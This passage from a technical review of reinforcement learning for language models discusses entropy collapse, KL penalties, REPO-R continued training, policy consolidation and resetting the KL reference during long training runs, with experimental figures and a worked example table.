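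*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, used a target entropy of 0.2 in several experiments. Its training batches left out problems whose sampled answers all earned the same reward. On such problems, as in a low-reward stretch, an entropy bonus would push the model towards randomness with nothing to oppose it.

A controller based on average entropy also does not account for where in the output the model is uncertain. Variety is useful when the model is choosing a method but harmful when it is partway through writing a number. *PAEC* (2026) therefore applies its penalty only at positions likely to affect later reasoning, and only when entropy there falls below its starting level.

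Cui and colleagues instead use a method called KL-Cov, which penalises changes in the probabilities of the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse. In the first step of one run, the covariance averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 for all tokens. KL-Cov applies the penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, which were the top 0.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in a 32-billion-parameter one. It raised average mathematics scores from 38.6 to 40.6 in the smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 in the larger one. The penalty's reference is the policy that generated the latest answers, so it slows the loss of variety without tying the model to its original behaviour.

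### Starting a second task with entropy intact

Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods can still learn in new environments. Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, tested one of these methods, REPO-R, by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model first on simulated customer service and then on following precise instructions (Becker, Philips and Garg, 2026, *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*). REPO-R rescales the advantages to keep entropy near a target, doubling or halving the strength of the correction as needed.

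With GRPO, entropy fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 during the first task, recovered briefly when the second began, and fell to 0.05 again. With REPO-R, it stayed around 0.26. Both models did about equally well on the first task. On the second, the GRPO model improved at first, then got worse, ending near 0.61, while the REPO-R model was still improving at the end. A third run, with a higher entropy target for the second task, did better still and lost no more on customer service than ordinary REPO-R.

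This is a company's account of its own experiment, and it is better evidence about learning the second task than about keeping the first. The GRPO model was trained with GRPO in both phases, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a collapsed starting point from that of GRPO itself. Training the REPO-R model on the second task with GRPO would help separate them.

### A chain of past policies

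The other difficulty in a long run is choosing the reference for the KL penalty. A frozen reference never includes newly learned skills, while one that changes at every update loses old skills quickly, by the factor λ/(λ + τ) derived earlier. In 2019, Kaplanis and colleagues introduced policy consolidation, which combines references that change at different speeds.

Their agent has a chain of policy networks. The first acts and learns from reward, while the others are hidden and serve as memory. KL penalties between neighbours pass recent behaviour down the chain and pull the acting policy back towards older behaviour. Another penalty limits how fast each network can change. Its weight is 0.5 for the acting policy and quadruples with each step down the chain. If one network takes 1,000 updates to adapt, the network four steps down takes roughly 256,000.

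The agent does not need to know when its task changes. Kaplanis and colleagues trained it on pairs of simulated movement tasks, switching between the two tasks every million steps for 20 million steps. On average, it did better than several versions of PPO. With a simulated humanoid, no version of PPO learned both tasks, while the agent kept improving at both.

They also trained agents to wrestle against copies of themselves, then matched each final agent against its earlier versions. The final policy-consolidation agent beat nearly all of them. PPO agents with a weak or adaptive KL penalty lost to many of their earlier versions, which suggests they had forgotten how to counter old tactics.

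Like kickstarting, however, the chain applies its penalties only in the situations the acting policy currently visits, so it doesn't directly protect behavior in others. Each movement task also returned after a million steps, and even the slowest network could forget a skill that goes unused for much longer.

### Resetting the reference

A simpler approach keeps one frozen reference and occasionally replaces it with a newer copy of the model. NVIDIA researchers used this in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover ProRL), standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective.

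In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight consecutive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. When scores fell or stopped improving, they sometimes reset the reference and the optimiser, which stores running averages of past gradients. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on the puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

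The clearest evidence for resetting comes from the end of the first run. Continuing with the same settings caused scores on competition programming problems to drop sharply, whereas scores kept improving after a reset. But this comparison does not show whether the new reference or the fresh optimiser made the difference. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data or more answers per problem.

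The optimiser may be causing the sudden jumps in KL that *Scaling Up RL* reports. According to the survey, the penalty adds β · (π_ref/π − 1) to the factor that multiplies each sampled token's gradient. With β = 0.0001, this term is only 0.0001 for a token whose probability is 0.5 under the reference and 0.25 under the current policy. For the term to reach 1, about the size of a typical advantage, the current probability would have to fall to 0.00005, and the model would then almost never sample the token. The penalty is therefore negligible for most tokens and occasionally very large, which could explain the jumps.

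Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty. The NVIDIA researchers suggest that it helps when training starts from a model that already reasons well. But the Skywork team, which also started from such models, dropped the penalty because it limited improvement, especially in later stages. Lambert reports that in a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward.

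The two-action equation shows the benefit and risk of resetting the reference. Suppose a new skill starts at a probability of 0.05 and has a reward advantage of 1, with β = 0.5 and no entropy bonus. In each phase, its log-odds settle 2 above the reference's. Suppose also that an unused skill starts at a probability of 0.95, and that interference leaves its log-odds 0.5 below the reference's at the end of each phase.

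| End of phase | New skill, fixed reference | New skill, reset each phase | Unused skill, fixed reference | Unused skill, reset each phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.28 | > 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Resetting the reference lets the model build on what it has learned, and the KL penalty then also protects skills acquired since the last reset. But the penalty no longer pulls lost skills back to their original level. Each small loss of skill becomes part of the next reference, so the losses add up.

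Lowering β gives the policy freedom to learn similar to that from resetting the reference. If β is divided by the phase number and the original reference is kept, the new skill settles at the same points as it would with resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods using a reward from a learned model of human preferences. The falling coefficient worked better than a fixed one but not as well as resets, probably because a recent reference keeps the policy where the learned reward is still accurate. This favors resetting when the reward is imperfect, but it does not show which method preserves more old skills.

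If a developer resets the reference to the latest weights after scores have dropped, the KL penalty will hold the model near its damaged state. Using a snapshot from before the drop avoids this, but only if the developer has been testing the skills that matter. For skills that no longer appear in training, a KL penalty towards the original model on stored prompts could continue to protect them after every reset.
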